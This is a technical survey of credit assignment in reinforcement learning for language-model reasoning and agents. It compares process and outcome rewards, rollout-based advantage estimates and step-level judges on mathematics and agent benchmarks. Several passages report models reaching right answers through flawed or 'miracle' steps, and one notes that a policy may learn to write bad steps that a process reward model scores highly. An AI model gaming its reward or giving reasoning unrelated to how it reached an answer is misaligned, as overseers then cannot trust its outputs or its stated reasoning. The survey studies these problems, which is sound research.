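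The same verdicts had different effects depending on how they were used. The reward model could average them over many solutions and learn what correct steps have in common, while training directly on solutions with right answers also copied their flaws. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom help. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a judge on outcomes alone and found that it could locate faulty steps.

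### Human labels on each step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used far more human labels and harder problems, which came from the competition dataset MATH. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. After filtering, OpenAI had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

The researchers compared reward models by *best-of-N selection*. A fixed model writes N solutions, the reward model picks one, and a program checks its final answer. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat the outcome reward model, which did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome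 reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, however. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model as a substitute for human labelers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. The small models received one of three kinds of label:

- a label on each step, up to the first mistake;
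- one label for the whole solution, positive only if the large model accepted every step;
- one label for the whole solution, based only on the final answer.

Lightman and colleagues used two outcome baselines because checking final answers has two weaknesses. It accepts false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and it doesn't locate the mistake in a failed solution. The labels in the second baseline avoid most false positives but still don't locate mistakes. They did noticeably better than checking answers, and step labels did better still, so both weaknesses matter. Lightman and colleagues consider the second baseline more relevant because false positives may be unusually common in MATH, but they leave the choice to the reader.

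### Choosing a solution and training a policy

These comparisons don't settle whether uniform credit is a good way to train a policy, because best-of-N selection never updates the model that writes the solutions. The outcome reward model was trained with the outcome label copied to every token, but Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions using only its prediction at the last token. They therefore compared ways to score complete solutions, not ways to divide credit among steps. In a policy update, wrong labels on single steps can cancel out over many trajectories. But the policy also adapts to the reward, and may learn to write bad steps that a process reward model scores highly.

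Step labels also carry more information per solution. A right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit. If a failed solution has 16 steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, identifying that step provides another four bits. Step labels could therefore produce better results on the same set of solutions even if the outcome method made perfect use of every verdict.

Mang and colleagues changed the training reward, scoring each whole solution against a rubric written for its problem. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on these scores and gave it 1,024 attempts at each problem in AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students. The model reached at least one right answer backed by valid reasoning on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% after training on final answers alone. This reward is a better verdict on the whole solution, like Lightman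 and colleagues' second kind of label, so the gain doesn't come from labelling steps separately.

Rewarding only the steps can also cause problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with only process rewards often contradicted itself, perhaps because each step could look plausible without fitting the others. This evidence is limited because the model is very small and another language model identified the errors.

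### How often right answers hide faulty steps

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 of how often right answers come from wrong reasoning vary widely. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) and *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used people to check the reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) used a language model as the judge, and *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) counted solutions that fell below a cutoff on a reasoning score.

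| Source | Set-up | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Right Is Not Enough* | 146 olympiad problems | 50% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Competition problems with a final answer | 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost 30% for o3 |
| Mang and colleagues | 32 problems prone to false positives | 14% for GPT-5, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42% for Claude Sonnet 4, 48% for o4-mini |
| *FAPO* | Solutions from various models | 20% to 40% |
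| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 50% to 69% |

Mang and colleagues chose problems on which a weak model had reached right answers only through flawed reasoning, so their rates are probably higher than usual. All the models in the table are also much less capable than the best current ones.

Rates from model judges need extra caution. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a domain expert confirmed only 7 of the 15 step errors that a model judge had reported in solutions with right answers. The judge also missed many real errors.

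An error in a solution doesn't always affect the final answer, because reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps supported the final answer in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems. It found that about 89% of the errors played no part in the answer, usually because the model had changed its approach or corrected the mistake. A grader who rejects any solution with an error will therefore reject some whose final argument is sound.

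The opposite error, blaming sound steps for a wrong answer, is also common. Most of the solutions that Lightman and colleagues collected looked convincing but reached a wrong answer. Only 13.2% of those from the main phase had a right answer, yet 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, not counting any steps after the first mistake. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled every step in solutions to very hard problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

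*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) found both errors in newer open models. The experiment cut off the last 10% of the model's thinking and had the model finish again. Many failed attempts had been on the right path, while some short successful ones led to wrong answers when the model redid the ending.

### When the reasoning is the result

The grader of a proof examines its reasoning. If a careful grader accepts a proof, every step in it should be valid, so false positives occur only through grading errors. But a rejected proof can still contain many sound steps.

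Models have improved quickly at proofs. People judged 43% of the 5,062 proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' 2025 collection valid. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 proved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, with full marks given only to complete arguments. Weaker models solved Problem 3 in none of their 18 runs.

False positives can return if a model grades the proofs. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) scored 30 out of 42 at the same olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Model judges had credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but official graders gave each only one point out of seven. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean avoid this risk because software checks every step.

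### Does training on outcomes make reasoning sounder?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that it should, under one main assumption. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound solution has the right answer and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. With large groups, the average GRPO credit is

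$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for sound solutions},\qquad -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for unsound ones},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If $\alpha>\beta$, training favors sound reasoning on average, even though it never checks a step.

Suppose 40% of solutions are sound, and sound solutions succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 50%. The overall success rate is then 66%, and the average credit is +0.51 for sound solutions and −0.34 for unsound ones. A success rate of about half for unsound solutions is plausible in some settings. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a given text, 49.5% of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

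But the theorem treats all unsound solutions as one group. In the same example, a shortcut that works 80% of the time beats the overall success rate, so it gets an average credit of +0.30. Training will reinforce it until the model's other solutions do better. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce wrong reasoning when their assumption fails, for example because a bias from earlier training happens to produce right answers.

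They also tracked a 32-billion-parameter model through outcome-only training, using a smaller model to judge its reasoning. The proportion of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training and kept rising. But a substantial share of the model's solutions still contained flaws after it had learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly. On harder questions, accuracy improved faster than the soundness of the reasoning.

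*FAPO* reports instead that about 30% of right answers still had flawed reasoning as accuracy rose. It simulated stages of learning using the model's accuracy on each question, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens during training. Reasoning could also improve overall even if the flawed share stayed constant. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and 30% of right answers still have flawed reasoning, right answers with sound reasoning rise from 28% to 56% of all attempts, and those with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 24%.

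In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, adding outcome training after imitation did not change the rate of faulty reasoning by a statistically significant amount (11.4% before, 12.1% after). So although outcome training can make reasoning sounder, it doesn't reliably remove flaws that still lead to right answers.

### Steps that the answer does not depend on

Even a perfect judge of validity can reward a step that didn't contribute to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at different points and measured how likely the model was to give the same answer as it did after the full reasoning. If that answer is just as likely before the reasoning begins, the written steps probably didn't produce it.

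Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, judging it only on outcomes. After training, the reasoning had less causal influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 17, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. This worked about as well as training with reasoning on tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and unclear. On the other tasks, accuracy was about 18 points higher when the model was trained with reasoning. The model was small and many of the tasks were puzzles, so these proportions may not apply to large models on long mathematical problems.

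Mang and colleagues found a similar problem in competition mathematics, where some solutions contained *miracle steps*, jumps to the right result without a valid derivation. When they made the model give only an answer, the right one was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of false positive. They suspect that the model had memorized some answers, although with 64 candidates, informed guessing could also have produced the right one.

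In such cases, a positive label on a sound line can teach the model to write clear explanations without crediting the computation that produced the answer. To find out whether a line affected the answer, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the answer changes.

### What step labels cost

Labeling steps by hand takes a lot of skilled work. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Labelers first had to match the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They saw the correct final answers, which exposed them to the outcome bias described earlier. The researchers chose convincing wrong solutions for labeling, and they estimate that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful for training as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

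Uesato and colleagues accepted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators, even though the problems were at school level. They later discarded the work of four of them because of low agreement with the others, which removed 21% of the training labels. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 expert judges graded about 5,000 proofs of olympiad-style problems as valid or invalid over four weeks. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time if their errors were independent.

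In Uesato and colleagues' study, human labels were less reliable on right-answer solutions, where they are needed to catch the errors that an answer check misses. In the training data, which included many failed solutions, labelers agreed 92% of the time on the first mistake. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a right-answer solution was valid throughout, but because most of these solutions were valid, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

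## Can credit for single steps be worked out from outcomes alone?

Outcomes alone are enough to estimate how much a step changed a model's chance of success, if the model can return to the middle of an attempt and finish it many times. But these estimates take a lot of computation, and they don't show whether the step was true. Some methods that take less computation need a reference solution as well as the outcome.

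### Finishing the same solution many times

To estimate the value of an intermediate state, a developer can stop the model after a step, let it finish the solution several times and count how often it succeeds. This is easy with text, because the model only has to reread the unfinished solution and continue. With $K$ continuations and verdicts $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the estimates are

$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t)=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

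Suppose a model finishes a solution 16 times from the point just before a step, and 12 attempts succeed. It then finishes 16 times from the point just after the step, and 5 succeed. The estimated values are 0.75 and 0.31, so the estimated advantage of the step is about −0.44. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{16}+\frac{0.31\times0.69}{16}}\approx0.16.$$

The step almost certainly did harm, but its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to −0.75. Measuring smaller effects takes many more continuations. If a step lowers the chance of success from about 0.55 to 0.45, it takes about 200 continuations on each side just to get the standard error down to half the effect.

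The amount of computation depends on how much text remains to be written. Suppose a solution has 20 steps of 50 tokens each, we are judging the tenth, and continuations are as long as the original ending. The 32 continuations then take 16,800 tokens, nearly 17 times as many as the solution itself. Judging all 20 steps takes 168,000 tokens, as many as 168 complete solutions. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this total by about four.

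In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used 100 GPU-hours to make estimates of this kind for 30 competition problems, each with up to 40 segments. They also found that stopping continuations early to save computation cuts off many that would have reached the right answer, so states look worse than they are.

### Using continuations during training

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimates in place of the critic that the training method PPO normally relies on. The model writes nine continuations from each intermediate state, and every token in a reasoning step gets that step's estimated advantage. The continuations are used only to estimate values, not for training. Even with one continuation per state, the gradient is correct on average, though noisy.

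In one example, the model's chance of success is 0.4 before and after the first line of a solution, rises to 1.0 after the second, and stays there for the remaining three. Only the second line gets credit. Uniform credit would instead subtract the starting value from the verdict and give all five lines +0.6. Across a sample of competition problems, most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

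They compared methods on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved:

| Model and test | Before this training | GRPO | PPO with a critic | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

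GRPO started from PPO's settings and received some further tuning. All methods trained on 64 solutions per question, but VinePPO also generated the continuations, so the methods in the table didn't use equal compute. A VinePPO round took up to five times as long as a PPO round with the smaller model, and up to twice as long with the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best MATH accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model, and about two thirds with the larger.

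On MATH, the smaller model's score rose from 19.9% with one continuation per state to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. A critic was not always better than uniform credit. On the same task, a DPO variant that weights all tokens in an answer equally reached 19.2%, while PPO with its critic reached 18.1%.

### Why a critic can fail to rank steps

To find out why the critic did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of many states from 256 continuations each. With the larger model on MATH, the critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average. GRPO's group mean, used as the estimate for every state, was off by 0.15, and VinePPO's estimates from nine continuations were off by 0.03.

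The critic was much worse at comparing alternatives. Given five possible next steps from the same state, it identified the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes, which is usually a sign of a well-trained critic. A critic can predict outcomes well by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, but that doesn't help it choose between five continuations of the same solution.

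The critic's errors grew as the solution went on, even though later steps are closer to the outcome. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the openings of solutions resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. Estimates from continuations instead became more accurate towards the end, when the model's remaining choices had less effect on the result. Early steps are therefore harder to estimate by resampling, and they also require the longest continuations.

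### Labels that mean "the model can still succeed"

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, labels a step by sampling continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer. A process reward model trained on these labels can then score the steps of new solutions without further sampling.

Fan and colleagues object that such methods count a step as good if any continuation from it is correct. In the example with 16 continuations, the states before and after the step would both pass this test, although the step cut the chance of success by more than half. Even a state with a 10% chance of success would pass 81% of the time.

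They also report results on ProcessBench, which asks a model to find the first error in a solution or confirm that there is none. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9 out of 100, while a model trained from the same base on human step labels scored 56.5. Their scores were close on school-level problems (62.5 and 68.2) but far apart on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (7.7 and 44.3).

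Noise explains part of this gap. SCAN, a later method that cleans up labels from continuations, scored 61.7, though it used a newer base model. Another reason for the gap is that ProcessBench tests whether a step is correct, while continuations measure how the step affects a particular model's chance of success. That chance can rise after an invalid step and fall after a valid one. Continuations also don't show whether a person would approve of the step.

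### An advantage can serve as a reward, but a Q-value can mislead

Developers can use estimates of these quantities as rewards for single steps and train a policy to maximize the total reward. Jia and colleagues class Math-Shepherd's step reward as a Q-function, the chance of success after the step. In 2024, Amrith Setlur and colleagues introduced process advantage verifiers, reward models that instead estimate the advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. These models are fitted to estimates from continuations.

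Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can replace the original reward without changing which policy is best. The policy that completes the solutions, $\mu$, doesn't have to be the policy in training, $\pi$. The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. On average, the advantage of a step under $\mu$ is the reward at that step plus the change in $\mu$'s value from one state to the next. When we add up these advantages along a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, whichever policy chose the steps. This leaves

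$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu),$$

where $J$ is a policy's average verdict. $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest average verdict. With Q-values, an extra term remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t Q^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t V^\mu(s_t)\Big].$$

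The extra term rewards $\pi$ for passing through states where $\mu$ would do well, even if $\pi$ could do better elsewhere.

Jia and colleagues give an example with two steps. The first step leads to room B or room C and earns nothing. In room B, the good option earns 1 and the bad one 0. In room C, the good option earns 2/3 and the bad one 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes to room B and takes the bad option in either room. Under $\mu$, room B is therefore worth 0 and room C is worth 1/2.

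| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, good option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room B, bad option | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Room C, good option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Room C, bad option | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on the Q-values goes to room C and earns 2/3 when it could have earned 1, because the Q-values count the expected reward of room C twice, once for entering the room and again for the step taken inside. The advantages add up to the true reward on every route, because $\mu$ earns 0.

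The problem arises only when training adds up Q-values as rewards. The policy gradient avoids it by using each step's Q-value only for that step.

The theorem is about which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. If $\mu$ almost never succeeds, nearly all the reward falls on the step that produces the right answer, which is nearly the same as rewarding only the outcome. The same happens if $\mu$ almost always succeeds, because earlier steps barely change its chance of success.

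Estimation errors matter too. Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss by $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the coverage ratio and $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error in the advantages. For 20 steps, a coverage ratio of 4 and a typical error of 0.05 ($\varepsilon = 0.0025$), the bound is 4. This is uninformative when verdicts lie between 0 and 1, because the loss can't exceed 1. A fitted reward model may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

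### Restarting where an attempt went wrong

VinePPO samples continuations from every step, although most steps hardly affect the outcome. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) restarts from only one point in a failed attempt. For each problem, the model writes four solutions from the beginning and four from the restart point. GRPO compares the four restarted solutions with one another, which cancels out the effect of the earlier steps they share, and trains only on their new text. Within each solution's new text, every step still gets the same credit.

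They tried picking the restart point at random, and they tried having the model reread its failed attempt, identify the first wrong step and restart just before it. Both methods use only the outcome and the model itself, and they need about as much computation as GRPO with eight solutions.

Random restarts did about as well as GRPO. Restarting at the step the model identified gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks with a Qwen model and 6 of 10 with an OLMo model, in comparisons that also included three other methods. On programming problems, this method reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times as fast, although training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests.

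The evidence for self-located restarts is weaker than their number of wins suggests. The models trained on olympiad problems, but neither method improved the Qwen model's score on new olympiad problems, which was 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after self-located restarts. The large differences were on other subjects, such as physics, where the score was 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after restarts, but the latter had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs.

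Samanta and colleagues also prove that the choice of restart point matters in an idealized algorithm. Suppose a share $p$ of states offers a much better step than the policy's usual one, and the rest offer almost no improvement. A learner that can perfectly recognize the improvable states needs only $p^2$ times as many samples as one that cannot, and its guaranteed improvement per update is larger by a factor of about $1/p$. If one state in ten is improvable, that means a hundredth of the samples and about ten times the guaranteed improvement. In the programming experiment, about half of the model's chosen restart points came after the step that Claude Opus 4.5 identified as the failure. At least one of four restarts succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the earlier text was clean and in 16.3% when it already contained the error.

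Restarting doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. In InT, a method by Yang and colleagues, the model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds its first error and writes a single step to replace it. The model then trains on the steps before the error plus the replacement, and afterwards goes through ordinary reinforcement learning.

They tested the replacements on 334 hard problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts:

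| The model continues from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% |
| The steps before the error | 0.073% |
| The steps before the error, and the error | 0.071% |
| The steps before the error, and a correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% |
| The steps before the error, and a correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% |

The error hardly changed the success rate because the model would almost certainly have failed anyway. The estimated advantage of the erroneous step is therefore close to zero, and no realistic number of continuations would have identified it as the error. The correction raised the success rate about 22-fold, but most of this gain required the reference solution, so the method uses information beyond outcomes.

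After both stages of training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored nearly 14 percentage points higher than it did before them on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. This gain includes the contribution of ordinary reinforcement learning with uniform credit.

### Dividing the verdict without new continuations

Other methods keep the finished solution and divide its credit among the parts.

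**Progress towards a known solution.** RREDCoT, from Ielanskyi and colleagues, splits the reasoning into segments and asks how much each one raised the probability of a known answer $y^*$ and a known solution $u^*$:

$$\text{share}_t\propto\big[p(y^*\mid s_{t+1})-p(y^*\mid s_t)\big]+\big[p(u^*\mid s_{t+1})-p(u^*\mid s_t)\big].$$

The model only has to compute how probable an existing text is, which is much faster than writing a new one. But if the model takes a valid approach that is very different from the reference solution's, the reference becomes less probable and useful segments can lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues expect this to be rare in mathematics.

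They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and compared the result with GRPO:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

Uniform credit accounted for most of the improvement on the three AIME tests and beat RREDCoT on one of them. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO, which could have used the extra compute to sample larger groups and reduce the noise in uniform credit. In a smaller experiment that replaced the reference with the model's own answer, RREDCoT beat models trained with GRPO on three of five tests and lost on two.

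**Influence on the answer.** OAR, the method in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, needs no reference solution. It blanks out one token at a time and measures how far the model's probabilities for its final answer shift. Tokens with a large influence get more of the credit or blame, and the total stays the same. A cheaper version estimates all the influences from a single backward pass through the network. The experiments also included a control that gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks:

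| Model | Uniform credit | Random weights | OAR, cheaper version | OAR, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

Random weights did almost no harm. Because they are unrelated to success, on average they shrink the update without changing its direction. We would expect this from the averaging argument for uniform credit, and it shows that unequal credit does not improve training by itself.

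Weighting by influence added about two points. The full version made the update phase take 4.2 times as long per token, and the faster version 1.4 times as long. The gain depended on the settings. With a stricter cutoff for which tokens count as influential, the faster version scored 74.2% on MATH500, below ordinary GRPO's 75.8%. When it raised the weight of influential tokens without lowering the weight of others, training became unstable and the score fell to 61.3%.

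Ielanskyi and colleagues doubt that influence should guide credit at all. They found that a token's influence correlates closely with the size of its gradient, so ordinary training already makes larger updates for influential tokens. They also point out that influence identifies the tokens that produced the answer, which are not necessarily the ones that made it correct. OAR uses the outcome to decide whether credit is positive or negative, so an influential correct step in a failed solution gets extra blame.

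*SSVPO* adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint gain by giving each member of a group its average contribution over the different orders in which the group could have formed. If either of two steps is enough to solve a problem, the ordinary advantage gives all the credit to whichever comes first, because the second then adds nothing, while the Shapley value gives each step half.

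SSVPO estimates such shares by rearranging the steps into alternative chains of reasoning. It also finds steps that earn no credit, which helps to shorten solutions. On seven benchmarks it outperformed GRPO and VinePPO, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and up to 18.1% fewer tokens. However, a rearranged chain may make no sense, for example if a line of a proof comes before the line that defines its terms.

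### A judge that learns step labels from outcomes

TIPS, a method by Fan and colleagues, estimates whether steps are correct instead of how they affect a model's chance of success. A language model acts as a judge. It reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only this prediction. GRPO then gives the same credit to every token the judge wrote, including step labels that nobody has checked. Careful checking tends to lead to better predictions, so training reinforces it.

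A 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome. The older model trained on human step labels scored 56.5. Uniform credit can therefore train a model to label each step separately with fairly good accuracy.

Fan and colleagues support this with a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

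$$\text{information about steps}\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ before the judge reasons, when it has only its initial reading $R$. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate $P_e$. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when all the true step labels $Y$ are known. If the first term is 1 bit, the judge is wrong 10% of the time and the third term is 0.1 bits, the bound is about 0.43 bits. That is far less than the 4 bits needed to locate the first error in the earlier 16-step example. A judge could satisfy the bound by recognizing that something is wrong without knowing where, so the evidence that it locates errors comes from the experiments.

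The experiments also show when the method fails. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse. It had apparently learned to recognize failed solutions without finding the faulty step. Another judge's ProcessBench score rose by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them without reasoning first.

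Better step labels also barely improved the choice between finished solutions. When the judge picked one of eight solutions to each problem, accuracy rose only from 72.8% before training to 73.3% after. On agent tasks, the judge's accuracy at finding the first wrong action rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent can fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, so there may be no clearly wrong step.

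## What goes wrong when a whole agent task earns one verdict?

When a whole agent task earns one verdict, training gives the same credit to the few actions that decided the outcome as to many harmless ones, and it penalizes good actions when a run fails through bad luck. Agents can still learn a lot this way in simulators that restart the same task many times. Crediting actions separately has brought large improvements on longer tasks, but it works only if states recur, diagnoses are mostly right or developers can repeat a run from the middle.

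### A search that went in circles

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a failed attempt in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent had 30 actions to find some lettuce, clean it and put it on a side table, but it never found the lettuce. A language model that saw only the actions and the environment's replies picked the ninth action as the decisive mistake. The last column shows how the paper's own method, FAULT, divided the blame.

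| Actions | What the agent did | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Opened the fridge and found a cup and a potato | 0 |
| 3–8 | Searched four more places for the first time | 0 |
| 9 | Went back to the fridge | 82% |
| 10–14 | Returned to two places and tried two new ones | 0 |
| 15 | Returned to a cabinet it had found empty | 18% |
| 16–30 | Mostly revisited places it had already searched | 0 |

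All eight attempts at this task failed, so GRPO gives every action zero outcome credit. If some attempts had succeeded, GRPO would have penalized all 30 actions in this attempt equally, including the sensible search at the start.

Zhu and colleagues chose this attempt because their method and the judge agreed, but the diagnosis is still debatable. Going back to the fridge on the ninth action wasted only that action, and the agent had 21 left. It failed because it kept returning to places it had already searched, starting with the fridge.

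### Luck, irreversible actions and hidden states

The verdict on an agent includes some luck, because the environment can respond to the same action in different ways:

$$R(\tau)-V(s_0)=\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\big[V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The first sum is the contribution of the agent's actions. The second is luck, meaning how much better or worse things turned out after each action than they do on average. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of success and looks up a train time online. The lookup works 80% of the time, and the chance of success then rises to 0.8. Otherwise the service times out and the chance falls to 0.3. The average chance after the lookup is 0.7, so the lookup's advantage is +0.2. If the service times out, the luck term is −0.4, and the agent's chance of success drops from 0.5 to 0.3 even though the lookup was a good action.

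The luck terms average to zero over many runs, so they add noise to uniform credit but no bias. Subtracting the value of the current state can't remove this noise, because the luck comes after the action.

An agent also can't undo some actions. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent that opens the wrong product page can go back, but buying the wrong product ends the task. Uniform credit penalizes that purchase no more than the harmless search before it. On a live site, a developer can't cancel the purchase and try another choice to see where it leads.

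An agent can also fail without making a bad decision. It may lack information it could not have obtained, or it may make a sensible attempt to gather information and find nothing. Zhang's survey distinguishes both cases from bad decisions, but most credit-assignment methods don't.

To resample from the middle of an agent's run, researchers would have to restore the files, web pages and databases to their state at that point, and the log may not include all of that information. Zhang proves that without such restoration, researchers may not even be able to tell from the records whether an action helped or did harm.

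For example, suppose a website is in condition A half the time and condition B the other half, and the log doesn't record which. The agent clicks the left button in A and the right button in B, and always succeeds. The left button might work in both conditions and the right button only in B, or the right button might work in both and the left button only in A. Always clicking left would succeed every time in the first case and half the time in the second, but the logs would be identical.

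### Agents that learned from one verdict

Despite these problems, training with uniform credit has produced capable agents. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), ordinary GRPO, used as a baseline, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 14.8% to 77.6% on ALFWorld and from 7.8% to 66.1% on WebShop. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model not trained on these tasks, reached 60.3% and 35.9%.

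Three conditions helped. The simulator could start eight attempts from the same situation, so differences in their outcomes did not come from the difficulty of the task. An ALFWorld attempt lasted at most 50 actions, and attempts were easy to repeat in large numbers. In a similar experiment, *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 150 rounds, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per round. Over these 19,200 attempts, success on ALFWorld rose from 7.6% to 66.3%.

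Much of this effort produced no signal from the verdicts, because all eight attempts at a task often had the same outcome. In the first round, all eight failed on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of the 16 WebShop tasks. The ALFWorld result is roughly what we would expect, because an agent that succeeds 7.6% of the time fails all eight independent attempts with probability $0.924^8$, or 0.53. Later in training, the verdicts also give no signal when all eight attempts succeed. In preliminary runs by Zhu and colleagues, 59% to 64% of groups had eight identical outcomes.

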